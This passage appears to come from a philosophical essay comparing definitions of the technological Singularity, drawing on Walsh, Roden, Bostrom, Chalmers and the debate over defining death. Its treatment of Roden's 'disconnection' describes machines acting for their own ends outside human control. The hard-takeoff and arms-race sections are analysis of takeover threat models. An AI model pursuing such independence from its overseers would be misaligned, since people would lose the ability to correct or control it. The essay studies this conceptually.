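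A drawback of this definition is that nobody can know a singularity has begun until it has almost finished. If machines redesigned themselves for ten years, surpassed every human in intelligence, and then reached a physical limit halfway to AI++, no singularity would have taken place. The word "rapid" also excludes the slow transition that Vinge hoped for, even if it ended in the same superintelligence.

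### Walsh's tipping point

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects to treating human intelligence as special. He describes intelligence as a spectrum that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to the human, and he adds that human intelligence itself spans a range. People who expect runaway growth to start once machines pass us rarely specify whether the machine must pass the average person or the most intelligent person ever. Copernicus and Darwin both showed that humans were less special than they had thought, and Walsh expects AI to do the same.

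A common argument for setting the threshold at human level is that only humans can design new intelligence, so a machine that matches us should be able to do so too. Walsh replies that this assumes its conclusion, because we don't yet know whether human intelligence is enough to design a machine that can start runaway self-improvement. He accepts that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, but sees no reason why it should be the human level.

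His own definition places the Singularity at the point where we build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself and its intelligence "starts to grow exponentially fast", soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. Human level is only a stage the machine will pass on the way. A machine far below that level would meet the definition from the moment it began to redesign itself, provided that the growth followed.

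The researcher whose gains halve can redesign herself, but Walsh's definition excludes her because her growth isn't exponential. He describes almost the same case, in which a system could improve itself infinitely often but never more than double its intelligence, because each change is half the size of the one before. This is right if the first change adds half of the original level. The definition also excludes the violinist, because she doesn't redesign anyone.

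Walsh's objection is strong against the claim that the growth of machine intelligence changes at human level, but much weaker against the claim that human level matters because passing it affects people. Machines that surpass lawyers will affect lawyers, even if the machines improve no faster that year than in any other.

Sandberg describes a model that explains why human level might look like a tipping point even if it isn't one. In the model, machine intelligence grows at a constant rate, but people hardly notice differences between minds well below their own. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale, the average person 90 and the ablest person 100, and a machine gains 5 points a year. The machine takes sixteen years to get from the mouse's level to the average person's, and most people see it as stupid throughout. It then overtakes the upper half of humanity in two years, still gaining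 5 points a year.

Walsh expects machines to exceed us, and in 2016 he thought superhuman AI was thirty or forty years away. But he doubts there will be runaway growth, mainly because being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. He pointed out that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech but had not improved deep learning itself, which still depended on human ingenuity. That example is now out of date, since models write much of the code that laboratories use to train their successors. The distinction still holds, because people direct that work and AI can't yet do the most important parts alone.

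### Roden's disconnection

The philosopher David Roden leaves intelligence out of the definition. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012), he argues that a descendant of ours, which could be a machine as well as a child, becomes posthuman when it leaves the "Wide Human" and can act for its own purposes outside it. He calls this a disconnection. The Wide Human is the network of people, institutions, tools and domestic animals in which each part serves human purposes. An intelligence explosion might cause a disconnection, but so might other technologies.

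Neither the researcher nor the violinist has disconnected, because the researcher needs laboratories, suppliers and colleagues, and the violinist plays in an orchestra for a human audience. A person with an IQ of 300 who still held a job and paid rent would not have disconnected either. But even a colony of machines less intelligent than we are could disconnect if it mined its own ore, built its own replacements and could pursue its own ends.

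Vinge thought the Singularity would likely make posthumans independent of ordinary humans. The physicist Gregory Benford, one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, expected posthumans to keep depending on ordinary humans for their physical needs. Vinge disagreed with him only on this point. He thought it plausible that posthumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not particularly need ordinary humans.

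Defining the Singularity as disconnection captures a fear that the other definitions leave out, that we might lose all control over what we have made. But it is a poor definition, because it excludes a superintelligence that transforms the world on behalf of a government. Independence also comes in degrees, since a machine might own its servers and still buy its electricity from a human company.

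The table applies the four definitions to three of our earlier cases.

| Definition | Researcher who gains 10 points every round | Machine that surpasses everyone but that only people improve | EURISKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's crossover | Yes, from her first treatment | No | Probably not, because Lenat did so much of the work |
| Chalmers's rapid rise to superintelligence | No, because she is too slow and stops far short | No, because people create every version | No |
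| Walsh's start of exponential self-redesign | No, because her gains are equal and do not compound | No, because it does not redesign itself | No, because its improvement ran out |
| Roden's disconnection | No | No, because it serves its owners | No |

None of these four definitions counts the arrival of a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity as the Singularity. Someone who holds the threshold definition has a reason to reject all four, since such a machine could put every doctor and lawyer out of work. Combining a threshold with a process makes a definition stricter, so it excludes more of the cases that people on one side or the other care about.

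### Whether the dispute is only about words

If everyone agrees on what the researcher, the violinist and the machines do, the dispute over whether any of them is a Singularity can look empty. Bostrom raised this possibility in his 1998 comments on Vinge, where he distinguished three claims that people made under the name "Singularity". Verticality is the claim that technological progress will at some point become extremely steep, Superintelligence is the claim that minds far superior to ours will exist, and Unpredictability is the claim that we can't foresee what comes afterwards.

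Vinge seemed to accept all three claims: that progress would shoot upwards, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the results would be unpredictable. Bostrom asked what we should say if the first two turned out to be true and the third false. We could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", though one that people should settle to avoid talking past each other. The three claims can be true or false in eight combinations. Only one of these counts as a singularity if all three claims must be true, but seven do if any one claim is enough.

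Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had built Unpredictability into the definition of the singularity, because it discouraged them from thinking about what would come next. If nothing we do now has foreseeable effects after the singularity, we have no reason to try to make the transition go well. He believed some predictions were possible, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A year earlier, he had argued in a message to the Extropians' list that a singularity defined by the failure of prediction would be "observer-moment relative". If he could make one meaningful forecast about the far future, the singularity would not occur for him, but it might still occur for his neighbour.

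Chalmers later proposed a test for disputes of this kind in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and try to restate what they disagree about. If they find a disagreement that was part of the original dispute, that dispute was not merely verbal. Otherwise, they were arguing only about the word. For example, astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet but agree on its orbit and size have little left to argue about once they stop using the word "planet".

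Suppose Walsh tells a supporter of the threshold definition that machines will surpass us by 2056 but that there will be no Singularity. The supporter replies that Walsh has just predicted one. If they stop using the word, they have nothing left to dispute, because both expect superhuman machines by 2056 and no runaway growth. The same is true of the violinist, since both sides agree that she is more intelligent than anyone else and that nobody has used her intelligence to improve a mind.

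Good and Walsh would disagree even if neither used the word "Singularity", because their dispute is about how hard it is to improve a mind. Good thought that a machine that surpassed us would certainly set off an intelligence explosion, and Walsh doubts it. The argument over whether the Singularity began in 2026 is only partly about the word. People who stopped using it might still disagree about whether Anthropic's research would continue without its staff, and evidence could settle that.

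Sometimes the test has to be repeated. Two people who stop using the word "Singularity" may end up arguing about whether an uploaded person who now thinks a thousand times faster is more intelligent than she used to be. If they also stop using "intelligent", they can agree that she would finish legal work sooner than a good lawyer and that, given enough time, she could have had all the same ideas before.

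Vermeulen, in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's miss some cases because they start from the meaning of the disputed sentence. In her view, a dispute is merely verbal when two people use the same sentence to mean different things. Two engineers might both define the Singularity as "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" and still misunderstand each other. One says it will come next year, meaning a program in her laboratory, while the other denies it because he has in mind the upheaval he expects such programs to cause. They would soon discover the misunderstanding if each explained what would have to happen next year for the prediction to come true.

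Disagreements about words can also be substantive. Two people may know that they use a word differently and argue about how everyone ought to use it, which philosophers call a metalinguistic negotiation. The choice of definition can have serious consequences, as it could if governments signed a treaty that took effect when the Singularity began.

### Death as a process or an event

Doctors and lawyers have had a similar dispute over how to define death. By the late 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had stopped, and surgeons had begun to transplant hearts. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that doctors treat permanent loss of brain function as death. Three years later the journal *Science* published an exchange about whether death happens at a particular moment.

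The biologist Robert Morison argued in *Death: Process or Event?* (1971) that death doesn't happen at a single instant, because organs and cells fail at different times. He thought people had turned an abstraction into a thing. He concluded that instead of looking for an exact moment of death, doctors should ask whether prolonging a failing life was still worth the burden on the patient and everybody else.

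Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist, replied in *Death as an Event* that Morison had confused dying with death. He argued that the organism as a whole dies, though dying may be gradual and some cells live on for a time. We can't conclude that there is no moment of death just because we find it hard to identify. He also thought Morison had mixed up when a patient is dead with when it is right to let a living patient die, two questions that doctors should keep apart.

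By Chalmers's test, Morison and Kass disagreed about more than the word "death". Even if they had stopped using it and agreed on the order in which the organs fail, they would still have disagreed about whether doctors may weigh the value of a patient's remaining life.

Kass's reply supports the threshold definition. A standard can be hard to apply near the boundary and still identify a real event, so uncertainty about the day a machine passes us doesn't show that it never will. But Kass could point to a change in the organism as a whole, from alive to dead. Intelligence has no obvious equivalent, since a mind slightly above human level differs only in degree from one slightly below it.

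Brain death, a point within the process of dying, is closer to Bostrom's crossover. Doctors chose that point because they had watched a great many people die and knew that the process can't be reversed after it. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so nobody can say at what point one would become irreversible.

The law also had to set a time of death, even if biology didn't supply one. A surgeon has to know when she may remove a heart, and a court may have to decide which of two spouses died first. People who need a definition of the Singularity for a practical purpose can likewise choose one that suits that purpose.

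### What each definition is for

Forecasters need an event they can date, and the threshold definition gives them one. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge puts the event between 2005 and 2030. That range has four years left at the end of 2026, after which anyone can check whether he was right.

Only someone who knows what Vinge would have accepted can check his prediction. Suppose that in 2030 a machine surpasses every mathematician but negotiates worse than a good diplomat. His supporters will say he was right, his critics will disagree, and his text doesn't settle the dispute. A forecaster can prevent this by naming a test in advance, but a test that is easy to check may measure something less important. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 was a clear and datable event, but the people who run the test didn't take it as proof of general intelligence.

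A more serious objection to relying on a dated event is that it may come too late to be of use. Vinge thought whatever set off the Singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, who might believe they were "just tweaking some parameters". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described a hard takeoff as one that might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Even a forecast that was correct to the day could therefore leave people no time to act.

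People who want a warning therefore need to measure the process. In a page also called *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist think tank Transpolitica argues that people must act before the Singularity passes beyond human influence. It borrows the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's idea of "singular points", at which a tiny cause has an enormous effect, such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside.

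In 1998, Vinge suggested several signs that the Singularity might be on its way. One was that the best research groups were no longer short of skilled people, and another was that workers lost their jobs to machines and found no others. He also expected a change in how people made software. He would bet on stagnation if the most powerful systems were still conventionally engineered, but he thought the Singularity likely if their makers had turned to methods closer to biology, whose results nobody could fully determine in advance. This last sign has appeared, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers train instead of writing line by line. It is weak evidence, however, because developers would train networks in the same way if progress were about to level off.

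A measure of the process gives the least warning when the machine is improving fastest, which is when people need warning most. Suppose again that a machine starts at 40 points, gains 10 in its first round, and passes the ablest human at 100. Nobody can calculate a gain ratio until the second round is over. If the ratio is 0.9, the machine passes 100 in its ninth round, so people have seven rounds in which to respond. If the ratio is 1.5, it passes 100 in its fourth round, so they have only two, which might last a weekend in a hard takeoff.

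False alarms are the opposite problem. A government that halted research whenever improvement sped up would have stopped many projects that later slowed down by themselves, and people would soon ignore the alarms. Publishing the measure could also do harm. Vinge feared a hard takeoff during an arms race more than almost anything else. He imagined two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win, spying on each other and taking growing risks in the final hours. If a public index showed one state pulling ahead, the other might take those risks sooner.

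Anyone using a measure of improvement also has to choose the reading that calls for action, as Anthropic did when it chose a doubling of its pace of research. That choice reintroduces a threshold, but it applies to the speed of improvement and leaves open whether any machine has surpassed a human being.
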